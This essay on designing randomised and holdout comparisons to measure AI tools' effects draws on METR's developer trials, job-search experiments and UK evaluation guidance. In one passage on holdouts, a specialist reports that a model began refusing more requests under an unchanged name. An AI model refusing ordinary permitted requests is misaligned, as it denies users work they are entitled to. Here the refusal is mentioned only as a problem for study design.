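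The ministry can choose regions deliberately and still leave part of the choice to chance. In the example, East and West average 100, and so do North and Capital, so the match would be equally good whichever pair was the pilot. Tossing a coin to pick the pilot pair would stop officials from giving the system to the regions where they expect it to look best.

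## Measuring effects after most people have access

All of these designs need people or places without the AI system, at least for a while. Once a tool is in everyday use, researchers can often get such a group only by asking people to stop using it, and many refuse. METR, an American research organisation that tests AI systems, had this problem when it repeated an experiment on software developers.

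### Developers who would not work without AI

In the original experiment, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 experienced developers to list real tasks, such as bugs to fix, in open-source projects where they had worked for five years on average. For each of 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. Each developer worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill between developers mattered much less than they would in a trial that gave AI to only some developers.

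Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the experiment they still believed it had saved them 20%.

In August 2025 METR started again with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex that can carry out a whole coding task. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten of the original developers came back, 47 new ones joined, and together they submitted more than 800 tasks.

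| | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, but METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and more than these figures suggest.

Developers who joined METR's study had to accept doing about half of their tasks without AI. Those who expected the most from AI had the most to lose from this, and a growing share of them stayed away. Those who did join chose which tasks to submit before they knew whether they could use AI on them. When METR surveyed them, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

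The coin flip is fair among the tasks that developers submit, but they submit the tasks on which they expect AI to help least. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI would cut the time by 10% on six of them and by 50% on the other four. If the developer submits only the six, the experiment measures a saving of 10%, although the saving across all ten would be 26%.

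Some developers also dropped tasks after learning they had been randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned that way. This undermines the randomised comparison. If people abandon the hardest tasks when they can't use AI, the tasks they finish without it are easier than the ones they finish with it, and working without AI looks faster than it is. Developers also often worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long the task had taken, which could make the measured effect of AI too large or too small.

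It is hard to say how much this matters. METR (2026) thinks the selection affects a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but that the missing developers are probably the most active users of AI. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimates a speed-up of 6% over the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. If half of the work was missing and resembled the most favourable cases in the data, the overall speed-up would be about 20%.

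This is a deliberately generous guess, and half is probably too much, since METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who held back some tasks, not the share of tasks they held back. But finishing a task in 2 hours instead of 20 saves 90% of the time, far more than any saving TFD estimates from the submitted tasks. A few such tasks among the missing ones could push the true figure well above 20%.

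METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Generous pay makes up for the annoyance of working without AI, so the cut probably drove some people away. METR concludes from its interviews and surveys that higher expectations of AI were the main cause and lower pay a smaller one. It can't separate the two with much confidence, because both changed between the experiments. Offering $150 to a random half of the new recruits would have shown how much the pay mattered.

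METR suggested six approaches. More people might take part and follow the rules if experiments were shorter and more intensive, perhaps with higher pay. Giving everyone the same fixed task prevents developers from choosing which tasks to submit. Randomly assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing also stops people from holding back particular tasks, but it gives the keenest users an even stronger reason to refuse and makes the estimate less precise. The other three approaches are to study records of how developers use AI, write better questionnaires, and test what agents can do alone, none of which requires a group working without AI.

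METR has since tried several of these. From February to April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers (METR, 2026). The median respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI, and put the increase in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong developers had been in 2025, gave the lowest estimates of value.

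METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies on the company's internal data, much of which Anthropic removed from the published version. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace and tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. The assessment is mainly a before-and-after comparison, so the 80% figure depends on METR's judgement of what else changed at the company.

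The newest result comes from METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model (trains it further for a particular purpose). They were randomly assigned to work with either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, so people had less reason to refuse to take part, but the experiment can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. It was also a pilot with a single task.

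### Prompting people to use what they already have

An encouragement design avoids refusals because everyone keeps access to the tool. Researchers randomly choose who is encouraged to use it, for example with a reminder or a training session. The encouraged group then uses the tool more, and researchers compare the two groups' results.

Suppose a ministry gave all its officials an AI assistant a year ago, and only some of them use it. The ministry picks 1,000 officials at random for a training session and compares them with another 1,000 who get no training.

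| | Prompted | Not prompted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials who use the assistant regularly | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Cases closed per official per week | 20.6 | 20.0 | 0.6 |

The session produced 200 extra users and 600 extra cases a week, or 3 cases per extra user. As in the correction for leakage during a waitlist, this calculation divides the prompt's effect on the outcome (0.6) by its effect on use (0.20). It assumes that the prompt affects results only by getting more people to use the assistant, which could easily be false here. If the trainer also showed everyone a shortcut in the case-management software that saved each person enough time for 0.2 extra cases a week, the assistant accounts for only 0.4 of the 0.6. The true effect of use is then 2 cases a week, and the ministry has overstated it by half, because dividing by 0.20 multiplies any side effect of the prompt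 by five.

A one-line reminder has fewer side effects than a training session, but it probably changes fewer habits. The ministry could instead train both groups and leave the assistant out of one group's session, so that everyone learns the shortcut. It should also check whether the prompt makes existing users rely on the assistant more heavily. Their extra cases would add to the top of the fraction without adding new users to the bottom, making the result too high.

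As with leakage, the result applies only to people whose use depended on the draw. If the ministry only wants to know whether to train the rest of its staff, it can skip the division and use the 0.6 cases a week that the session adds per official trained. That figure is valid even if the shortcut produced some of it.

Encouragement designs need large samples. If a prompt raises use by 20 percentage points, the measurable difference between the groups is a fifth of the effect of use. The required sample grows with the inverse square of that fraction, so the trial needs 25 times as many people as one in which everyone in the treatment group uses the tool and no one in the comparison group does. If the prompt raises use by only 10 points, the trial needs 100 times as many. A government department with tens of thousands of staff and weekly case counts could run the 20-point trial, but a firm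 with 300 employees could not.

Studies that measure a tool's effects by encouraging people to use it need people who have the tool but aren't using it. British departments had many such people during their Copilot trials. But a reminder to use AI would probably change very little among the developers METR wanted to study.

### Taking a tool away

Hospitals have the same difficulty with services that they introduced long ago without a trial. *Impact of disinvestment from weekend allied health services* (Haines, Bowles and colleagues, 2017) reports two stepped-wedge trials on Australian medical and surgical wards. In the first, wards gave up their existing weekend service from physiotherapists, occupational therapists, social workers and other allied health staff in stages. In the second, they received a redesigned weekend service, again in stages. Both trials compared the service with no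 weekend service (Haines, O'Brien and colleagues, 2015, *Study protocol for two randomized controlled trials*).

Sheikh (2017), in *Decommissioning care*, calls this "incremental removal and reinstatement" and notes that the trials tested for non-inferiority. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers decide beforehand how much worse an outcome they could accept, then check whether the data rule out anything worse. Suppose a hospital would tolerate one extra readmission per 100 patients to save money. If the confidence interval for removing the service runs from 0.5 fewer readmissions to 0.7 more, the hospital can remove the service. If it runs from 2 fewer to 3 more, the difference is not statistically significant, but the hospital has not shown that removal is safe. A ministry that wants to cancel an AI contract should apply the same standard, because small studies often find no significant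 harm even when there is some.

Removing a hospital service comes closer to never having introduced it than removing an AI tool does. Most patients who arrive after the removal have never been on the ward before, so they have no habits to unlearn, though the staff do. When an office loses its AI assistant, researchers measure the work of the same people who have adapted to it.

Adaptation changes the result even if nobody has lost any skill. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer with an eight-hour day. Writing a document takes an hour with or without AI. Writing a pull request takes an hour without AI and half an hour with it. Before AI, the engineer writes four of each per day. With AI, the engineer still spends four hours on each activity and so writes four documents and eight pull requests.

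| List of tasks | Time without AI | Time with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old list: 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 8 hours | 6 hours | 1.33 |
| The new list: 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 12 hours | 8 hours | 1.50 |

A trial that introduced AI and kept the old task list would find a speed-up of 33%. A trial that took AI away and kept the new list would find 50%, because the new list has more of the work that AI does well. METR shows that the gain in the value of the day's work lies between these figures if people choose their tasks sensibly and judge the time savings correctly. In another of its examples, where AI makes pull requests five times as fast, the range is much wider, from 67% to 200%.

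The drop in output when an assistant is taken away can be larger or smaller than the gain from introducing it, because people may have lost or gained skills while using it. For example, an office might close 108 cases a week with an assistant, but would close 100 if it had never had one, so the effect of introducing it is 8 cases a week. If the staff have forgotten how to draft difficult letters, taking the assistant away might leave them at 97, a fall of 11. If they have learned good phrases and arguments from its drafts, they might drop only to 103, a fall of 5.

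The fall in output after withdrawal is still the right figure for some decisions. A ministry deciding whether to renew its licences needs to know how much its present staff would produce without the tool, given what they have forgotten. It should withhold the tool long enough to see whether output recovers, since the office at 97 might climb back to 100 once people have practised.

Finding volunteers for this may be as hard as it was for METR. In its survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR considers the answers weak evidence because the question was hypothetical and employers, not workers, get most of the value. It suggests repeating the survey and actually taking AI away from some respondents for a month, which would give people a reason to answer honestly and also produce a small withdrawal trial.

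### Keeping a small group back from the start

In a holdout, the organisation leaves a small random group without the new system, or on an older version, while everyone else gets the release. If the holdout starts before general release, nobody has to give up anything they already have. Technology companies routinely do this with new features, and a few holdouts have lasted for years.

Facebook kept a random 0.5% of its users free of ads. Nine years into the experiment, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues used this group in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2025) to test whether ads make Facebook worse for the people who see them. They recruited 53,083 users, some with ads and some without, and measured how much each would have to be paid to give up Facebook for a while. Some participants had to deactivate their accounts in return for payment, so they all had a reason to answer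 truthfully.

The two groups valued Facebook about equally. In the 2024 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues give a median valuation of $31.95 a month and report that the study could detect a difference of $3.18. So ads might still lower Facebook's value by a dollar or two a month, but a loss of much more than 10% is unlikely. Either people don't mind the ads much, or the ads help them find things they want, which makes up for the annoyance.

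In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, people who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, according to slides by Collis. An analyst who judged Facebook by time spent would instead have concluded that ads made it noticeably worse.

Long holdouts can be biased by users leaving, a problem that short trials mostly avoid. The researchers recruited people who were still using Facebook. If ads had already driven away the users who hated them most, those who remained in the group with ads would be unusually tolerant of them, and the comparison would understate the harm. A company can check for this by comparing how many people in each group have left since the start. The filter also let a few ads through, which would shrink any difference slightly. Four of the seven researchers worked at Meta, Facebook's owner, which is hard to avoid when only the company can run the experiment.

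Everyone in the holdout still had Facebook and went without only one part of it. An organisation planning a holdout for an AI system also has to decide what to withhold. If a ministry withholds its assistant completely from 2% of staff, it can estimate what the assistant adds to whatever those people use instead. Even in METR's original experiment, developers working "without AI" could use search engines, which sometimes rely on AI. One of the 16 specialists interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had Copilot, so studies of Copilot have always compared it with an earlier tool.

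Withholding the whole product works only for people who have never had it. If the ministry forms its 2% group a year after launch, it will be running a withdrawal trial, because it will be taking the product away from people who already have it. It could still choose at random which new recruits get the product, although many of them will have used AI in their previous jobs.

Holding back a version is much easier to arrange after launch. The provider moves most customers to the new model and leaves a small random group on the old one for some weeks. Few of those customers will object, because they keep a tool they already know. Comparing the two groups shows whether the upgrade helped, which METR's pilot measured for Fable 5 and Opus 4.6. Teams can also run such comparisons outside a release. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* estimates that having engineers do 50 one-hour tasks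 with each new coding model would cost about $10,000. Each time a task is reused, it needs a new engineer, because someone who has already solved it will be faster.

Comparing each version of a model only with the one before it can hide the total effect. If each of five upgrades cuts the time for a task by 10%, every comparison finds a modest gain, but after the fifth upgrade the task takes 41% less time than it did with the original model. One of the specialists in the study by Paskov and colleagues called this the "boiling frog" problem. Multiplying the steps together gives the 41% only if people keep doing the same tasks, and METR's example of the engineer shows that they don't. Researchers could measure the total directly by keeping a small group on the original model, but its members would fall further behind their colleagues with every release.

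The old version also has to stay the same. Another specialist told Paskov and colleagues that, while the team was preparing a study, a model began refusing more requests under the same name, and that the earlier snapshot was no longer available. Only the provider can prevent this, by keeping a fixed copy running until the comparison ends.

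## Effects on people who were not given the system

A holdout or a waiting list makes a good comparison group only if the AI system doesn't affect the people who lack it. But colleagues share what they learn, and firms compete for the same customers. Economists call an effect on people without the system a spillover, and it can make a simple comparison overstate or understate the system's effect.

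### How spillovers distort a comparison

Suppose a town has 100 estate agents with 100 clients each, and half of the agents get an AI assistant that answers enquiries at night. The table shows three invented results, in clients per agent.

| | Agents with the assistant | Agents without it | Difference | Average change for all agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spillover | +10 | 0 | 10 | +5 |
| Agents without it copy ideas from the others | +10 | +6 | 4 | +8 |
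| Agents with it take clients from the others | +10 | −10 | 20 | 0 |

Comparing agents who have the assistant with those who don't misses most of the benefit when agents copy each other's ideas. If agents with the assistant take clients from the others, the comparison shows a difference of 20 (110 against 90), although the total effect is zero. It counts each client who switches as both a gain for one group and a loss for the other. If the other 50 agents then got the assistant too, they would probably win their clients back, and everyone would return to 100.

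Holland's definition of an effect works only if nobody's outcome depends on who else has the system, which Rubin called the stable unit treatment value assumption. To allow for spillovers, let $\bar Y(1,p)$ be the average outcome of people with the system when a share $p$ of the population has it, and $\bar Y(0,p)$ the average for everyone else. A simple comparison and the average effect on the whole population are then

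$$\underbrace{\bar Y(1,p)-\bar Y(0,p)}_{\text{simple comparison}} \qquad \underbrace{p\,\bar Y(1,p)+(1-p)\,\bar Y(0,p)-\bar Y(0,0)}_{\text{average effect on everyone}}$$

The missing quantity is $\bar Y(0,0)$, the average outcome when nobody has the assistant. A lottery among the town's agents can't measure it, because every agent without the assistant has competitors who use it. Randomizing whole offices instead helps if the spillover comes from agents learning from colleagues in the same office, but not if the offices compete for clients.

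### Randomising the share

Researchers can measure spillovers by holding two lotteries. The first sets the share of people in each area who will get the system, which is zero in some areas. The second picks the people within each area. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (Cai and Pouget-Abadie, 2022) calls this family of designs randomised saturation. An ordinary lottery among individuals is the special case in which every area has the same share, and a lottery among whole areas is the case in which every share is 0% or 100%.

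When half the people in some areas are given the system and nobody in other areas is, people without it in the first areas differ from people in the second only because some of their neighbours have it. The difference in outcomes between these two groups is therefore the spillover. Comparing people who have the system with people in areas where nobody does measures the gain to those who have it, but not any loss to others.

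A single lottery may be enough to measure spillovers in small teams. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) shows that researchers can estimate spillovers whenever every possible assignment has some chance of occurring. If a coin flip decides whether each member of a four-person team gets an AI assistant, about one team in 16 will have no users and about one in 16 will have four. A ministry with several hundred such teams could compare non-users who have zero, one, two or three colleagues with the assistant. This doesn't work for a labour market of thousands of people, because coin flips would always give the assistant to about half of them.

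### Job-seekers in France

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) used the two-stage design in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* to study intensive job counselling for unemployed graduates under 30. The French government paid private agencies to provide the counselling. The agencies received part of their fee when someone enrolled, more when that person found a job lasting at least six months, and the rest if the person was still employed six months later.

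The researchers sorted 235 local employment areas into 47 groups of five similar ones. Within each group, a lottery assigned each area a different share of eligible job-seekers who would receive an offer (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%). A second lottery chose who they would be. The main analysis covers 11,806 people who had not reported having a job when the lottery took place.

After eight months, people offered the programme were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than people in the same areas who were not. But those who were not offered it were 2.1 points less likely to have a long-term job than people in areas without the programme. Compared with people in those areas, people offered the programme were therefore only about 0.4 points more likely to have a long-term job, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

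Many people declined the offer and competed for jobs with those who accepted. The researchers estimate that for every 1,000 participants, the programme helped 36 find long-term jobs and prevented 48 of the 2,300 eligible non-participants in the same areas from finding one. An ordinary trial would have compared participants with neighbours whose chances of finding work had fallen because of the programme, so it would have shown 57 jobs gained instead of 36, and none lost. By that count, the government paid about €10,000 extra for each person who found work roughly four months earlier. After 12 months, people with and without an offer were equally likely to have a job.

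The estimate of 48 lost jobs is uncertain. The 2.1-point loss is significant only at the 10% level, and it appeared among men but not women, which the researchers had not expected and could not explain. The loss also did not clearly grow with the share of eligible people who had an offer. But on average only 19% of the young people looking for similar work were eligible, so raising that share from 25% to 75% raised the share of all competitors with an offer by just 9.5 points. Some of the people who lost out were probably not eligible, and the researchers had no data on them. In slides about the study, Crépon and colleagues asked, "Do we have the right labor market?"

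The results in weak labour markets make displacement more believable. Counselled job seekers displace others if the number of jobs is fixed, but not if employers create a job for every extra good applicant. Displacement should therefore be worst when jobs are scarce. In areas with high unemployment after the 2008 recession began, the loss to people not offered counselling was 7.7 points, according to J-PAL. A later two-level experiment in Sweden, *Does job search assistance reduce unemployment?* (2025), also found that job-search help lowered unemployment among those who got it and raised it among those who did not.

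### Algorithms that recommend jobs

Employment services now use algorithms to give job-search advice to far more people. In *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (2023), Altmann, Glenny and colleagues tested an online dashboard in Denmark that showed job-seekers vacancy information and suggested occupations to them, and varied the share of job-seekers with access between regions. They report that where fewer than half had access, the advice raised users' working hours and earnings by 8.5–9.5%, but where more than three quarters had access, users did no better than the control group. A government that extended the dashboard to everyone after a small pilot would therefore have expected a gain of about 9%, but might have seen none.

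Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023), in *How can AI improve search and matching?*, found less displacement on Sweden's largest job board. A machine-learning system recommended vacancies based on what people with similar interests had clicked on. The researchers randomised 1.9 million users and 605,000 vacancies, so some users saw no recommendations and some vacancies never appeared in them. They also divided the country into submarkets by commuting zone and skill group, and left a random selection of these out of the experiment.

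Users who saw recommendations had about 0.7% higher employment over the next six months. Vacancies that the system never recommended got about as many clicks in submarkets with the system as in those without it, and the firms that posted them employed about as many people. But the employment gain was so small that any displacement would also have been small and hard to detect.

A system can also be designed to reduce crowding. *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search* (Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues, 2024) tested a French recommender that spread about 500,000 job-seekers over 40,000 workplaces, taking into account how many people each workplace was likely to hire. Job-seekers who got its emails were 1% more likely to find a short-term job. The researchers also varied how often the system recommended each firm. Applications seemed to succeed less often at firms that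 received more of them, but too few people followed the recommendations for a precise estimate.

### Prices and neighbours in Kenya

Other spillovers reach people through prices and wages. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) measured these in rural Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly gave more than 10,500 poor households about $1,000 each. The payments equalled over 15% of a year's economic output in the villages that received them, enough to change the local economy.

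The researchers grouped 653 villages by location. They randomly assigned 33 groups to high saturation, where two thirds of the villages received money, and 35 to low saturation, where one third did. Within the chosen villages, every household with a thatched roof qualified. The villages received the money in random order.

The researchers visited all 61 local markets every month for at least two years, starting before any money arrived. They asked three sellers for the price of each of 70 products, such as vegetables, goats, nails and soap, and checked whether prices rose in a market when money reached the villages around it. The average increase was 0.1%, and even in the months with the largest payments it was below 1%. Egger and colleagues suggest that shops had spare capacity. The typical shop or workshop had only its owner working there, and businesses outside farming saw about two customers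 an hour, so they could sell more without hiring or raising prices.

The researchers also surveyed households that got no money. Eighteen months after the payments began, these households were spending 13% more than they would have without the programme, mainly because they earned more in wages. Recipients were also spending about 13% more by then, though they had probably gained more at first. Comparing the two groups' gains at that point would have shown almost no benefit. Each dollar given raised local economic activity by an estimated $2.50.

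A simple comparison of villages that received money with villages that did not found no gain in firms' revenue, even though revenue rose by 65% in the first group and by 48% in the second. People shopped and worked across village boundaries, and the average household lived within 2 km of seven other villages. The researchers therefore related each household's results to the amount of money that had arrived within 2 km of its village.

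### Can anyone randomise a technological revolution?

Oliver Hanney of VoxDev, a website about development economics, argues in *There is no randomising a technological revolution* that experiments like these can't answer the most important questions about AI. Hanney supports trials of AI tools for teachers or nurses, but such a trial only shows whether one tool improved one outcome in one place. It doesn't show how a country should grow if AI takes over the call-centre work it exports, or which industries will employ people who would once have worked in garment factories. Hanney wants economists to spend more time on scenarios, models of whole economies and informed speculation, even at the risk of being wrong in public.

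The French and Kenyan studies partly address this problem. Both randomised whole areas and measured effects on a market. The French study measured jobs lost by people outside the programme, and the Kenyan study measured wages gained by people who received no money. A government could do the same with an AI system by introducing it area by area, in random order, and surveying both users and non-users.

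This works when most of the competition stays inside the area. In France, only 17% of eligible young people who found a job had to move for it. In Kenya, firms said 88% of their customers came from their own village or a group of 10 to 15 villages around it. An AI system for job centres, schools or home care might have similarly local effects.

Comparing cities chosen by lottery with the rest works badly for call centres, because they can take contracts from firms in other cities. Suppose a lottery gives an AI assistant to call centres in 10 of a country's 100 cities, and they win 900 contracts from firms in the other 90. Each pilot city gains 90 contracts and each of the others loses 10. The comparison shows an effect of 100 contracts per city, although the country has gained none. The same problem arises with estate agents when the lottery is between people instead of cities. If the call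 centres win the contracts from firms in Manila instead, the country gains 90 per pilot city, but the study doesn't measure the losses in the Philippines.

Planners can sometimes draw better boundaries by grouping people who compete with each other, as the Swedish researchers did with commuting zones and skills. For programmers or translators who work online, that group may cover most of the world. Many price changes also cross boundaries. If an insurer cuts its costs with AI and lowers its premiums nationwide, customers in pilot and waiting areas benefit equally, so comparing them misses the benefit. Even the Kenyan study could not have detected a price rise that affected the whole region equally, although the researchers think a large one unlikely because the effects they found were so local. When a company releases a new model worldwide, no area with a share of 0% remains for comparison.

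Size is another obstacle. The Kenyan payments were less than 0.1% of the national economy and came from foreign donors, so the central bank had no reason to react and nobody had to pay higher taxes. A technology that transformed a whole country would probably affect every area at once, by changing interest rates, taxes and what people choose to study.

Hanney is therefore right that no lottery will show what AI does to a country's growth, or to wages that employers set nationally. But experiments can improve the models Hanney wants economists to use. Landais, Michaillat and Saez put the French estimates into a model of unemployment insurance. Generous benefits may make people search less hard for work, but society loses less from this if searching harder mostly takes jobs from others. According to Crépon and colleagues, using the French estimates raised the best level of benefits in the model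 by 10 percentage points of a person's former wage. An economist modelling AI and employment could similarly use the Danish results to estimate how much of each user's gain disappears once most job-seekers have the same advice, but those results would not help predict which new industries AI might create.

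## Objections, incentives and the power to require a comparison

An organisation may know how to keep a comparison group and still decide against it. Officials object that making people wait is unfair, that the results will be out of date, or that an evaluation will slow the rollout. Some would also rather not find out that a system they have praised has no effect. Any of these reasons may be enough to prevent a comparison unless someone has the power to require one.

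### Is it fair to make people wait?

Medical researchers usually justify a randomised trial by equipoise, which means that experts are unsure which treatment is better. Nobody is then knowingly giving either group the worse treatment. Equipoise still holds when a few enthusiasts favour one treatment, because it depends on the evidence and not on how confident any one person feels.

Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026), at Stanford University, reviewed 52 papers that measure how generative AI affects students or teachers. Students seem to learn more when AI explains unfamiliar material to them than when it does their work, but neither use reliably improves learning. In one study, Brazilian undergraduates who used AI prepared a presentation faster but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts.

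A school that waits for an AI tutor may be missing a benefit or avoiding a harm, because two recent trials found opposite effects. *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026), a note from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, reports that AI-guided maths lessons raised scores by 0.26 standard deviations in an eight-week trial with more than 1,700 junior-secondary students in Sierra Leone. That would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. At a university, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, according to a summary in Stanford SCALE's *Impact* (2026), a list of education studies. That would move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

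Even when experts already believe one option is better, scarcity can justify a lottery, as it did for the hepatitis B vaccine in the Gambia, which doctors already knew was effective against infection. The odds can be unequal. For example, a ministry could give offices with long backlogs a 75% chance of getting an AI system early and the rest a 25% chance, then compare early and late offices within each group.

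If nothing is scarce and the system probably works, the people who wait lose something, and how much depends on what they are waiting for. An office that gets a drafting assistant in September instead of March loses six months of a modest convenience. A delay in cancer screening is more serious. At the detection rates in the Swedish trial by Gommers and colleagues, a region where 1,000 screened women a year have cancer would miss about 67 more cancers at screening if it waited a year for the system. Few people would accept that for the sake of research, and after such a trial the region has little need for another group without AI. It could still compare two versions of the system, or two ways of using it.

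Organisers can also agree in advance that a trial may stop early. *Test and Learn*, a guide for British civil servants (Voisey, Crabolu and colleagues, 2026), describes Bayesian adaptive trials, in which researchers recalculate the probability that each option works as results come in. They can then assign more people to the option that is doing better or end the trial. However, a trial that stops as soon as the results look good tends to exaggerate the benefit, because it often stops when chance has made the results look better than they should.

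### Results that arrive after the model has gone

Oliver Hanney, who doubts that experiments can answer the largest questions about AI, also co-wrote the CGD note with four others. They examined 741 AI-related trials in the American Economic Association's registry, where researchers describe their studies in advance. The trials are planned to last 11.3 months on average, and AI companies release more than three generations of models in that time. Writing and publishing a paper adds more time.

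A ministry's own tool may change less often than new models appear, since its supplier does not have to adopt each one. The objection that findings go out of date is still serious, but how serious depends on the finding. If newer models are better, a benefit measured with an old one will usually persist, so a positive finding is more likely to remain true than a finding of no effect. Harms may not shrink as models improve. A student who uses a model to avoid writing an essay, for example, may learn even less when the model writes better essays.

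One specialist interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected someone who had never used generative AI to gain little from it, but to do much better after six months of practice. The results of a trial of beginners may therefore go out of date even if the model stays the same.

Keeping the same version running until the trial ends matters most when an update would reach some participants before others, because people in the same group would then be using different products. Paskov and colleagues point out that if an update reaches everyone who has the system on the same day, the comparison may still be valid, but it measures the effect of having a changing product over that period. This figure may be more useful to a buyer, provided somebody records which version was running and when.

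Short trials are another answer. The one in Sierra Leone took eight weeks, about half a model generation. Repeating a trial with each new model normally requires new participants every time, which one of the specialists thought was unrealistic. But a phased rollout supplies new participants with each wave. For example, researchers can measure the effect of May's version by comparing offices that start in May with offices still waiting, then use the June wave to test the next version.

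Repeated short trials cannot measure slow effects. Walker and colleagues found studies in which students kept their gains for three days to a week, but none that settles whether AI produces lasting gains in learning. To measure lasting gains, researchers would have to keep a comparison group for a year or more and accept that the model will change during that time.

CGD also suggests adding a third group, which gets a cheaper model or one that works on most phones. Its results would show the effect of a model that a government could afford to offer everyone. If the expensive model helps no more than the cheap one, the next upgrade may not add much either.

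### How much delay an evaluation adds

Suppose a ministry has 300 offices and its trainers can prepare 50 a month. The table shows how long the other offices wait after the first ones start, with and without this limit.

| Rollout | Average wait | Last offices start after |
|---|---|---|
| Six monthly waves, managers choose the order | 2.5 months | 5 months |
| Six monthly waves, a lottery sets the order | 2.5 months | 5 months |
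| The same lottery, with the last wave held back three more months | 3 months | 8 months |
| No limit, everyone starts at once | 0 | 0 |
| No limit, a random half waits three months | 1.5 months | 3 months |

When limited capacity already forces the ministry to roll out the tool in waves, choosing the order by lottery adds no delay. Holding back the last wave adds half a month to the average wait. If the tool helps each office close 4 more cases a week, holding back 50 offices for 13 weeks means 2,600 fewer cases closed. That is less than 0.2% of the roughly 1.56 million cases the ministry closes a year if each office closes 100 a week. In return, the ministry finds out whether it is getting the 62,400 extra closed cases a year that it thinks it is paying for.

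When there is no limit, the objection is stronger, because the evaluation is the only reason to wait. Making half the offices wait reduces the year's work by 7,800 cases, or 0.5%. That loss is still worth accepting if the ministry might cancel or change the tool after seeing the results, but even a small delay is a waste if it would keep the tool whatever the results were.

With a lottery, managers also can't start with the offices that are most ready, and someone has to collect data before the launch. Evaluation is most likely to cause a delay when evaluators arrive after the minister has announced a launch date. The UK Government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) notes that departments can deploy AI quickly, which leaves little time to plan, and advises them to involve evaluators while they are still designing the service.

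AI companies often release products in phases for their own reasons. One of the specialists who spoke to Paskov and colleagues called these releases a cheap and neglected opportunity for research. Their value for research depends on how the company decides who gets the product first. If it is short of computing power and adds regions one by one, early and late users may be very similar. If paying customers come first, they probably differ from everyone else in how much they use AI and what they use it for. Choosing the order at random within each group of customers would solve this without slowing the release.

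### Who can require a comparison

The British government's 2025 guidance on evaluating AI rollouts tells evaluators to consider an experiment first and to rule it out only if it is infeasible or inappropriate. It suggests randomising who gets access, when they get it, or who receives encouragement or training. If none of these is possible, a department could set a cut-off for who uses the system, or stagger the rollout so that evaluators can use difference-in-differences. The government argues that this is often easier with AI than with other programmes, because a department can control who has a digital tool and when. It also encourages evaluators to consult an ethics committee at the design stage.

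*Test and Learn* followed in May 2026 as an annex to the Treasury's Magenta Book. It recommends testing the riskiest parts of a policy on a small scale, then evaluating the whole policy before expanding it. Voisey and colleagues warn that a universal rollout makes a valid comparison group impossible, and recommend phased or randomised rollouts instead. One of their examples is Building Choices, a course meant to reduce reoffending. The prison and probation service first tested whether staff could deliver it in three prisons and two probation regions, then began a randomised trial.

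The two documents disagree on how to evaluate a service whose design keeps changing. Voisey and colleagues want a full impact evaluation to start only when the design is stable and nobody plans major changes, but an AI product that gets a new model every few months might never meet that condition. The AI guidance asks for evaluation plans that can cope with changes and for repeated evaluations after the rollout, which is the better rule for AI. Departments can still follow the spirit of the annex by sorting out logins, training and working procedures first, then evaluating the service while the underlying model changes.

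Neither document has the force of law. The AI guidance says what evaluators "should" do, and Voisey and colleagues describe a "clear expectation" that departments will evaluate public programmes. The UK Civil Service's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026) calls the Magenta Book "central guidance". An earlier edition existed during the government's Copilot trials, yet none of the three evaluations measured outcomes in a randomised comparison group. The Treasury could strengthen the advice by releasing money for a large rollout only after the department has named its comparison group.

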